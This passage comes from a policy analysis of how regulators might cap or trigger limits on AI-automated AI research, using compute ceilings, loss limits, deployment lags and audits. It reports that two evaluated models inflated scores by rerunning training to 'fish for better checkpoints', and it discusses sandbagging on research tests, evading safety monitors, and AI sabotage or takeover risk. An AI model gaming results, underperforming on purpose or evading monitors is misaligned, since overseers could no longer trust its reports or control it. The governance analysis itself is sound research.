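By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an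 interview published on 29 November. He used the term for AI helping to build its successors, which is broader than full autonomy, but the two statements are still hard to reconcile unless much changed in a month or the October measure missed something.

Epoch AI instead tested whether an AI can make a discovery without help. Its InnovationEval gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new technique for training a model after pretraining. It compared their results with a human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper that described it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting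 for that reduced the figure to 15%.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably read the human paper still failed to match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), answers "No". That answer rests on a single human paper, which is a thin basis for so broad a question, and Epoch describes recent progress as exceptionally fast.

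TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) isolates an AI's skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions by having a fixed coding agent do the practical work. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing good research questions is a separate skill. In a test on political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

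These findings are mostly compatible. A company can progress twice as fast with AI that still needs people to set its goals and catch its mistakes, so METR's result is consistent with Epoch's "No". A model can also be excellent at choosing experiments and poor at completing a project alone. The remaining disagreement is between METR's figure for Anthropic and Google's figure for itself, which may reflect a difference between the companies.

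A regulator's choice of measurement would have determined whether the trigger was met. Anthropic would have met a trigger set at a 1.5-fold speed-up, but Google would not. Neither would have met one set at OpenAI's fivefold level. No trigger based on full automation would have been met under InnovationEval, but a trigger set at expert skill in choosing experiments would already have been met under TasteVal.

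### Whether Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The threshold requires progress to reach twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic to expect that it will. METR's central estimate of 1.9 falls just short, but its interval extends well above and below 2. The acceleration must also be "plausibly attributable" to AI automating research, which is a weak requirement. Even Tadepalli's estimate, which puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, leaves AI a substantial role.

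The choice of baseline also affects how large the speed-up looks. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its baseline mostly reflects that faster pace. A baseline from 2022 or 2023 would probably have made the recent speed-up look much larger, but some of that speed-up would have had little to do with AI doing research.

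On this evidence, Anthropic had either met its threshold by October 2026 or come too close to it for the measurement to show a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

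METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on its own tests, its own monitoring and a staff survey, and had published only summaries of them. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, that possibility was METR's central finding about the company.

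### Pretraining loss, between input and capability

Pretraining loss is difficult to classify. Like computing power, it describes the training process and is a single number, but it also reflects improvements in training methods, which a FLOP count does not.

During pretraining a model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is

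loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

where N is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity would be 2. It would be as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely options.

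In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later methods mainly harness it. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to recognise tests more often, and current alignment checks to work less well on them.

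Under the proposed "common limits", developers would have to reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI before going beyond an agreed level of loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes an example from Pachocki: a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

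Loss has advantages for this purpose. Engineers track it throughout a training run, so a company could stop a run as it neared the limit instead of discovering a dangerous ability in a finished model. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought loss was much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from doing more with the same compute.

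*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A loss limit set 0.05 below the best current model's loss would be reached in less than four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

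Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss doesn't register the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
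| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch's public index also puts o3 ahead, at 147 to GPT-4.5's 137, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

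OpenAI's history suggests that such a limit could go untriggered for years. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. Most of the improvement came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering.

Kaplan also objects that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against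 a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so an outsider can compare the shapes of two labs' loss curves but not their heights. Part of the difference comes from how each company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other cuts it into 1,800, its loss per token is 0.65, and it appears to have passed a limit that its rival is far from reaching.

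Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would fall hardest on Anthropic. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would easily fix this. Finding a common test text would be harder, because no company can have trained on it, and OpenAI can't reasonably share its private code with competitors.

Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan wants companies to track loss along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Loss would then give an early indication of what a training run might produce. A regulator can't use it to determine that research capability has crossed a particular level, and a rule that relied on it for this would probably have missed the rise of reasoning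 models.

### What a trigger can require

The duties differ greatly in how much they slow research. Tighter security barely slows it, and a developer with perfect security could still automate its research as fast as it liked. Security is meant to stop a rival or a criminal from stealing a model that could speed up their own work, which is why OpenAI and Google DeepMind attach it to their lower thresholds.

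Outside review doesn't directly slow research unless the reviewer can withhold approval. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but could not stop a model, and the company could redact the supporting evidence. Review is still useful because it lets someone other than the developer say that a threshold has been passed.

A deployment lag is a rule that AI research may use only models that are at least a set number of months old, or newer models that are no more capable than the older ones. The company could still train its newest model and sell it for other work. With a six-month lag, the models available to researchers would keep improving, but six months late. If the efficiency that TasteVal measures kept doubling every three months, the permitted models would choose experiments a quarter as efficiently as the newest ones. The feedback loop would continue, with at least six months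 between creating a better model and using it to build the next.

A capability freeze instead sets a fixed level and bars any model above it from being used for AI research. The gap between the permitted and the newest models then widens as the newest ones improve. On the same assumption, it would be fourfold after six months and sixteenfold after a year. In practice, both rules should slow the trend, so these figures overstate the gap. A freeze also depends more on measurement, because someone must determine whether each new model is above the level, whereas a simple lag only needs a date.

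Under either rule, people can still do research and use the permitted models to help. In a comment on Pachocki's proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman raised Lifland's worry about a software overhang and applied it to any limit on the models a company trains. He preferred compute caps, with deployment lags as his second choice.

The strictest duty is a halt, which can mean stopping one training run, all training of more capable models, or all research that would improve them. OpenAI's Critical level requires the company to stop further development, which would cover more than the training pause it described in September. The rule also has to specify what ends the halt. Pachocki's answer is a milestone in monitoring. Stein-Perlman doubts that this is enough because nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and he thinks this is unlikely to change soon.

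## Ways of joining a ceiling to a trigger

Lawmakers who want both a compute ceiling and a capability trigger can join them in five main ways. In the definitions below, F is the size in FLOP of the training run that a developer wants to start, and C is the ceiling. S is the factor by which AI speeds up the developer's research, and T is the value of S that sets off the trigger.

1. Independent limits: a developer may train freely only if F ≤ C and S < T. Exceeding either limit is enough to stop it.
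2. Compute filter: evaluators test a developer only if F > C, and the triggered obligations begin only if the test finds that S ≥ T.
3. Adjustable ceiling: S determines C. A high result lowers the ceiling, and a low result raises it.
4. Milestone ceiling: C holds until developers reach a stated safety milestone, such as a reliable way to monitor their models. It then rises or disappears, while the trigger stays in force throughout.
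5. Sequence: different limits apply in different periods. For example, C might apply in the first year and T after that.

Suppose C is 10^26 FLOP, T is 2, and a developer that reaches the trigger must halt training until outside reviewers approve its safeguards. Suppose also that under the adjustable ceiling, each developer has its own limit, which drops to 10^25 FLOP if its speed-up is at least 2 and rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP if its speed-up is below 1.5. The table shows what four developers could do under each rule.

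| Joining rule | A: 5 × 10^25 FLOP, speed-up 1.3 | B: 5 × 10^25 FLOP, speed-up 2.2 | C: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, speed-up 1.2 | D: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, speed-up 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent limits | may train | must halt | run too large | run too large, must halt |
| Compute filter | may train, untested | may train, untested | may train after a test | must halt |
| Adjustable ceiling | may train | run too large | may train | run too large |
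| Milestone ceiling, before the milestone | may train | must halt | run too large | run too large, must halt |
| Milestone ceiling, after it | may train | must halt | may train | must halt |
| Sequence, ceiling period | may train | may train | run too large | run too large |
| Sequence, trigger period | may train | must halt | may train | must halt |

Every rule allows developer A to train and forbids developer D from training, so the choice of rule matters only for B and C. B wants to do a modest training run, but AI has more than doubled the pace of its research. C wants to do a very large run and gets little help from AI. B is the greater concern for anyone worried mainly about automated research.

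### Independent limits and compute filters

Independent limits stop a developer that exceeds either limit, while a filter stops only a developer that exceeds both. In the example, independent limits stop three developers and a filter stops one.

MIRI's draft agreement comes close to independent limits, because it bans the largest runs and lets inspectors pause smaller ones that show worrying capabilities. Independent limits could also arise without anyone planning them. If Congress capped research compute, OpenAI would be subject to both that cap and its own promise to halt at its Critical level.

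Using a compute threshold as a filter spares regulators from testing every developer, which would be slow and expensive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits for development above a compute threshold. The audits would cover the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee them and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The EU's AI Act uses its FLOP threshold in a similar way.

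This use of compute fits the views of the experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They disagreed about how useful training compute thresholds are, since these are easy to check but easy to game and soon out of date. They widely agreed that nobody should rely on compute thresholds alone.

But a filter makes the capability test depend on the compute count. B's run is half the threshold, so no evaluator visits B and nobody outside the company learns that its research is going 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2026, with progress about twice as fast as before and most of its new models below 10^26 FLOP.

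As methods improve, more developers will be in B's position. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for the run that D wants to start today will fall from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to below the threshold in about seven months, and to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of B's run, in a year.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold. The earlier proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues differ widely on how often to do this. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted governments to meet at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. At the sixfold rate, the threshold would have to fall by about a quarter every two months to keep covering the same models. With annual meetings, it would be six times too high by the next meeting.

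A very low threshold would catch B but would also cover a huge number of harmless projects. Miotti and Wasil proposed 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 running at half speed can perform in a little over three weeks. Filtering by a company's total research compute instead of the size of one run might work better. B would then face a test if it had a large stock of chips, even if its next model were small.

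Developers that a filter catches may still be hard to judge. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. He recommends first deciding what result would convince policymakers to pause development, then designing a test that could produce it.

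Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. C has a low research speed-up but wants to train a model larger than any the tests have covered. It could go ahead if the regulator had to show danger, but under their proposal it would have to wait until it had evidence that a model it hasn't built yet is safe.

### A ceiling that moves with test results

An adjustable ceiling catches B without separate tests for every small project, because the regulator already needs capability results to set the ceiling. Which runs are allowed depends on whose results the regulator uses. The example gave each developer its own ceiling. If all four shared a ceiling based on the fastest developer's speed-up of 2.5, it would drop to 10^25 and even A's run would be too large. A shared ceiling based on the average speed-up of 1.8 would stay at 10^26, and B could train.

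A shared ceiling restricts slow developers because of fast developers' progress. Individual ceilings avoid this, but they allow larger runs for developers that appear slower, which gives a company a reason to make its models underperform on research tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it had trained the models to underperform.

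IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposed a looser version of the rule in August 2026. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or making automated research safer (including by preparing society for its effects). The proposal would leave companies alone until they passed a threshold, which suits people who doubt that automated research will become dangerous, but it works only if the incentives outweigh the value of being first.

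### The AI Futures Project's plan

The August plan by Lifland and colleagues is more specific, though they worked it out in about a week and call it tentative. It would apply to US companies under federal law, and outside auditors with extensive access to each company would enforce it. The plan has four options, to be introduced roughly in order from the easiest to the hardest to carry out well.

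Option 1 is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use 100% of their computing power to serve outside customers. The pause is intended as a stopgap until something better is in place, and it would be skipped if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

Option 2 lets research resume if a company uses at least, say, 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. This leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

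Safety research often improves capabilities too, and an auditor would struggle to separate the two. The plan avoids this problem by requiring the company to publish the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used those chips to find a better training method would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its rivals. But a company that has to publish this work may keep its best production code out of its safety experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. Under the plan, the safety minimum would therefore start at about 5% and rise to 25% only after the publication rules had been adjusted until they worked.

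They estimate the effect by assuming that the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would, which brings effective research compute to 10% of the total. Under Greenblatt's formula, a drop from the 64% in Dean and Larsen's example to 10% would slow research to about 43% of its old pace if research labour stayed the same, or to about 16% if labour fell in proportion to compute, as it would if AI agents did all the research.

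As the capability trigger, the government would raise or lower the minimums according to how capable the best models are, including unreleased ones. It would measure them on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with private benchmarks added and a focus on risky abilities such as AI research. Small changes to the minimums would have large effects on capabilities research, which gets only what is left over. Raising the customer minimum from 70% to 73%, for example, would cut that remainder from 5% to 2%. Small audit errors would matter too. With a 5% remainder, an auditor who was wrong by one percentage point would misjudge the company's research allowance by a fifth.

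Option 3 restricts which models can do AI research. The paper proposes, as a best guess, a deployment lag of nine months. The public would get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, reversing the usual order and giving society more time to react. A lag allows faster progress than the compute minimums while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong. It would also delay AI systems becoming capable enough to sabotage research or build successors loyal to themselves.

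People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself may find a lag easier to accept than a compute cap, because they would expect to lose little from it. But auditors would need to inspect an AI's work and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would make those decisions harder.

Option 4 limits risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate how likely each company's operations are to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a ceiling, for example 1% a month. This would reward companies for safety measures other than slowing down. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, withdrawing that model would reduce the estimated risk far more than using 10% fewer chips.

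The 1% comes from an illustration in which AI takeover has a 75% chance if development goes at full speed, and good regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China overtake the US. Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months would carry a combined risk of

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

The authors admit that this is enormously high. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk. If the same three companies each stayed at 1% a month for 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60%. Slowing down would therefore help only if it reduced the monthly risk enough to outweigh the extra months.

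Lifland and colleagues still think that option 4 would be best if done well. They want the extra time to come later, when the danger is greater and the models can help more with safety research, whereas compute minimums provide most of it while models are relatively weak. But risk estimates are subjective. Companies would press the assessors for favourable ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute rule that applies to everyone.

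The paper advises picking only one of options 2 and 3, although the two restrictions slow progress at different stages and might seem to complement each other. A likely reason is that using both would require auditors to account for the company's chips and also judge what its AI agents were doing, all to slow the same research. The paper would allow the nine-month lag to be combined with a safety minimum, but it advises against adding the lag to the full set of compute minimums.

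The team was confident that aggressive limits should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which members' median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. The compute limits would therefore have their own capability trigger. In August the team disagreed about whether to start sooner. By December, Lifland (2026) was calling for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Under this proposal, if China refused and seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

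### Safety milestones and the jump when a ceiling rises

A milestone ceiling rises because safety has improved, not because a model has turned out to be weak. Pachocki's common limits and the ban that Scher and colleagues propose both work this way. Another proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would prohibit development above a level of "unacceptable risk" until there are adequate ways to make AI safe and controllable.

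The incentives are better than under an adjustable ceiling, because a company that wants to train a larger model has to improve its safety methods, or at least appear to, rather than appear slow. In the four-developer example, reaching the milestone frees only C. B and D still have to satisfy the reviewers because their research speed-ups haven't changed.

Raising or removing either kind of ceiling risks a sudden jump in the size of training runs. Suppose a company has just enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP when a ceiling takes effect at that level. Its stock of chips then grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing has, and methods become six times as efficient each year. The company can use the better methods in new models while the ceiling is in place, so evaluators see those gains arrive gradually. But if the ceiling is removed after two years, the company will have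 16 times as many chips, and its next run can be 16 times the size of its last one.

A halt on all training would lead to a much larger jump, because of the software overhang. If research into methods continued at full speed during a two-year halt, the company would resume with 16 times the chips and methods 36 times as efficient, so its first new model would have 576 times the effective compute of its last. With no limit, the company would have reached the same effective compute through a series of models, and its researchers could have found problems in each before building the next. After the halt, they would have to rely on tests and safeguards designed for a far weaker model.

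The usual reply is to raise the ceiling in steps. If each step doubled the ceiling and the company needed three months to train and test a model at each one, a 16-fold increase would take four steps, so the company would need a year to use all its new chips. The 576-fold gap would take ten steps, or two and a half years. Evaluators could stop the process at any step if a model behaved badly.

After a halt, a new run at the old ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have 36 times the effective compute of the earlier model, because methods would have improved since then. To restart with a model about as capable as the last one, regulators would have to set the new ceiling at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and raise it from there. They could do that only if they knew how much methods had improved, which companies have reasons to keep secret.

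Raising the ceiling in steps works as long as someone can still enforce it. Companies might abandon a voluntary limit, or a government might repeal a law, and then all the unused chips would become available at once. In *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, the open questions for a proposed charter between companies include whether chips should keep accumulating during a slowdown and whether the stockpile would become dangerous.

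### Limits in sequence

Regulators might also change the kind of limit over time, starting with what they can already measure and adding stricter tests when those are ready. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three types of limit and argues that lasting regulation would combine them in sequence:

- input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development;
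- safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further;
- speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress in a given time.

Leicht thinks input limits are popular but fairly easy to game. Safety gates correspond to the triggered obligations and milestones described above. Speed limits target the pace of AI development, which has become a problem in itself because a law can take longer to pass than a new generation of models takes to arrive, and regulators who rely on quarterly reports might miss a lot in between.

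Leicht separates slowing AI down from requiring it to be safe. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still support a speed limit. The limit would give people, such as those who defend computer networks, time to prepare for each new model. Leicht suggests that it could also suit people who want rapid progress, because a sudden leap in AI might lead a frightened government to nationalise the industry. If nobody prepares a workable speed limit, Leicht expects politicians to turn to blunt measures such as shutting down a company or banning new models.

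A deployment lag is one form of speed limit, and companies and researchers disagree about how long it should be. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law. The AI Futures Project's nine months is at least three times as long as Amodei's proposal. If the trend that TasteVal measured continued, a 14-day lag would leave the permitted models choosing experiments about 90% as efficiently as the newest ones. They would be half as efficient with a 90-day lag and an eighth as efficient with a nine-month lag.

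The order of the limits also matters. In the example, the ceiling applies a year before the trigger, and in that year B trains new models and does research that would have taken 2.2 years without AI. If the trigger came first, B would have to halt at once, but C could start its very large run before any ceiling applied. Starting with the ceiling makes sense if regulators don't yet have a test they trust. Delaying the trigger does the most harm if automated research is already fast, which was probably true of at least one company by late 2026.

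### How Plan A sets its limits

The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines several of these rules in a fictional history that runs to 2040. The US and China first locate nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They then ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power for about six months in 2029, according to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the proposal.

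When research resumed, it would take place in special data centres, and ordinary ones could run only approved models. AI systems that do AI research would have to run in the research centres, under the strictest controls. Research compute would be much easier to count, because inspectors could tell what most chips were for from their location. Companies would also have to make nearly all their research public, including their algorithms and code. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the hope behind this as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

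Plan A mainly limits capability, not FLOP. The two governments agree on a schedule for which capabilities are too dangerous and when a risk is worth taking, and they limit how fast companies may improve their algorithms. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay by a contributor to the proposal, describes a capabilities ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Better methods can't erode this form of the stepwise approach, but it relies heavily on accurate capability tests. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling, with AI at about the level of the best human experts. They then spend years using those systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

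The ceiling moves because its designers think that going too slowly is also dangerous. The agreement might collapse, as nuclear arms treaties have. The designers estimate that 1.5% of existing chips would stay hidden, and that a secret project using them could reach an intelligence explosion after just over a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually make dangerous projects too small for inspectors to find.

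A second limit restricts how fast hardware can accumulate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a cap that lets the production of computing power and robots grow fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap would be 5 billion H100-equivalent chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, give a limit of one doubling a year, though this may refer to the economy as a whole. Either limit would allow a very large stock of chips. At half speed, 5 billion H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 40 seconds.

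As long as the agreement holds, most of those chips run approved models for customers. If it broke down, companies and governments could switch them to research, a danger that Lifland and colleagues call "dry tinder". Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted in the review, worries that the race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. He gives the example of a world in which the risk of extinction was only 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion. The stockpile could end that shortage and cause the explosion.

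The review replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. Researchers would have spent the years of the agreement learning how to make AI safe, so they would begin the race better prepared, and people would still have some influence over how fast it went. That is a reasonable answer only if safety research goes well during the slowdown. Plan A's own remedy is the drastic one of making each country able to destroy the other's chips if the agreement fails.

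Companies would accumulate far fewer chips under a national limit than under an international one, because a national limit couldn't last as long. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If a company's chip stock quadrupled each year, it would have four times as many chips after that year, compared with 64 times as many after three years under an international agreement.

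## Whether two limits are harder to evade than one

Several of these designs apply a ceiling and a trigger to the same developer at the same time, partly in the hope that a developer who gets round one limit will still run into the other. The argument has three steps:

1. Each limit leaves some ways round it.
2. A way round one limit usually fails against the other.
3. So a developer that wants to escape the rules has to defeat both limits, which is harder than defeating one.

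Evasion here means either secretly breaking a rule or following its wording while defeating its purpose. Few people would dispute the first step of the argument. The second holds for only some ways of evading the limits, and the third depends on how the law combines the two limits.

### The ways round each limit

| Way round | Against the ceiling | Against the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better methods on the same chips | works | fails once evaluators test the new model |
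| Recording research compute as something else | works | fails once evaluators test the new model |
| Testing a model late or too little | fails | works |
| Making a model look less able than it is | fails | works |
| Having another company do the work | works | works until the developer's own models reach the trigger |
| Hidden chips | works | works if the models on them stay hidden too |

The main way around a compute cap is to develop better methods, which is legal unless the rules also restrict research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. A fixed cap on research compute would therefore block more and more of the compute-intensive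 ideas, since the counterpart of an idea that just fits under the cap today would need eight times the cap in three years. Ideas that need little compute would still be allowed, and Barnett doubts that compute caps would be enough alone.

Caps on training compute miss some capability gains from other sources. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that training a model to reason often adds more capability per unit of computation than other kinds of post-training. It also listed gains from distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and from tools a model can use after release, such as web search. A capability trigger can cover all of these if evaluators test the finished model with the tools it will have in practice.

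The strongest argument for combining the two limits is that the methods for evading a capability trigger don't work on a compute cap. A developer can evade the trigger by testing late, testing too little, or training a model to do badly on research tasks. None of this gives it more chips, so a developer at its research share cap stays at the cap whatever its tests show.

Outside help is harder to deal with. Another company could generate training data and sell it to the developer, and the computing would appear in the other company's accounts. Lifland and colleagues propose that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. A developer could also use a rival's public model to speed up its research before any of its own models reached the trigger.

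A developer can use hidden chips to evade both limits until someone finds them. Auditors can't count the chips in a data centre they don't know about, and evaluators can't test a model they don't know exists.

### What a second check adds

Suppose that auditors have a 60% chance of detecting a breach of the ceiling, and evaluators have a 50% chance of detecting a breach of the trigger. Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers are only for illustration. A developer that breaches both limits escapes only if both checks miss it. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching it is

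1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%.

If the checks fail together, the evaluators catch only developers that the auditors would have caught anyway, and the chance stays at 60%.

| What the developer breaches | Ceiling alone | Trigger alone | Both limits, independent checks | Both limits, checks that fail together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both limits | 60% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Only the ceiling | 60% | no rule broken | 60% | 60% |
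| Only the trigger | no rule broken | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer that needs to breach only one limit faces only one check. For example, developer B in the earlier comparison wants to do a modest training run while AI more than doubles the pace of its research. Adding a ceiling to the trigger does not help evaluators catch B. But if the law had only a ceiling, B would break no rule, so adding the trigger raises the chance of stopping it from zero to 50%.

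A developer can also change its plans. Developer D wants a very large run and has very fast research, so it would face an 80% chance of detection. If it shrank the run to fit under the ceiling and concealed only its research speed, the chance would fall to 50%. The second limit would still have made D give up the large run.

Real checks probably fall somewhere between full independence and failing together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has falsified records that both checks depend on, in which case both fail. For the overall detection rates to stay at 60% and 50%, the checks must succeed 75% and 62.5% of the time when the records are sound. If they are otherwise independent, the chance of catching a double breach is

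0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.375) = 72.5%.

The second check still adds 12.5 percentage points, compared with 20 if the checks were fully independent. If the chance of false records is 40%, the second check adds nothing.

This assumes the limits are independent. Under a compute filter, the regulator can stop a developer only if both checks catch it, so a violator has to evade just one. With the same detection rates, the regulator would catch a developer that breaches both limits only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, which is less often than with either limit alone.

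An adjustable ceiling has a similar weakness, because a ceiling protects against bad tests only if the test results can't raise it. If D could make its speed-up of 2.5 look like 1.4, it would escape the trigger, and its ceiling would rise far enough to make its very large run legal.

### Evidence that both limits depend on

Lifland argues that computing power that auditors can't see would defeat nearly any scheme for slowing AI research, including schemes that have no rules about computing power. If a company must run safety monitors on its research agents, it could switch the monitors off on chips that nobody is watching. If a trigger requires a halt, someone has to check that none of the company's data centres is still training. The trigger therefore needs reliable records of computing power even when the capability test works perfectly.

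A fixed compute cap depends little on capability tests, since an auditor can enforce it without knowing how capable the models are. But enforcing a capability-triggered halt requires knowing what the chips are being used for. Inaccurate compute accounting would therefore do more damage to a regime with both limits than inaccurate capability tests would.

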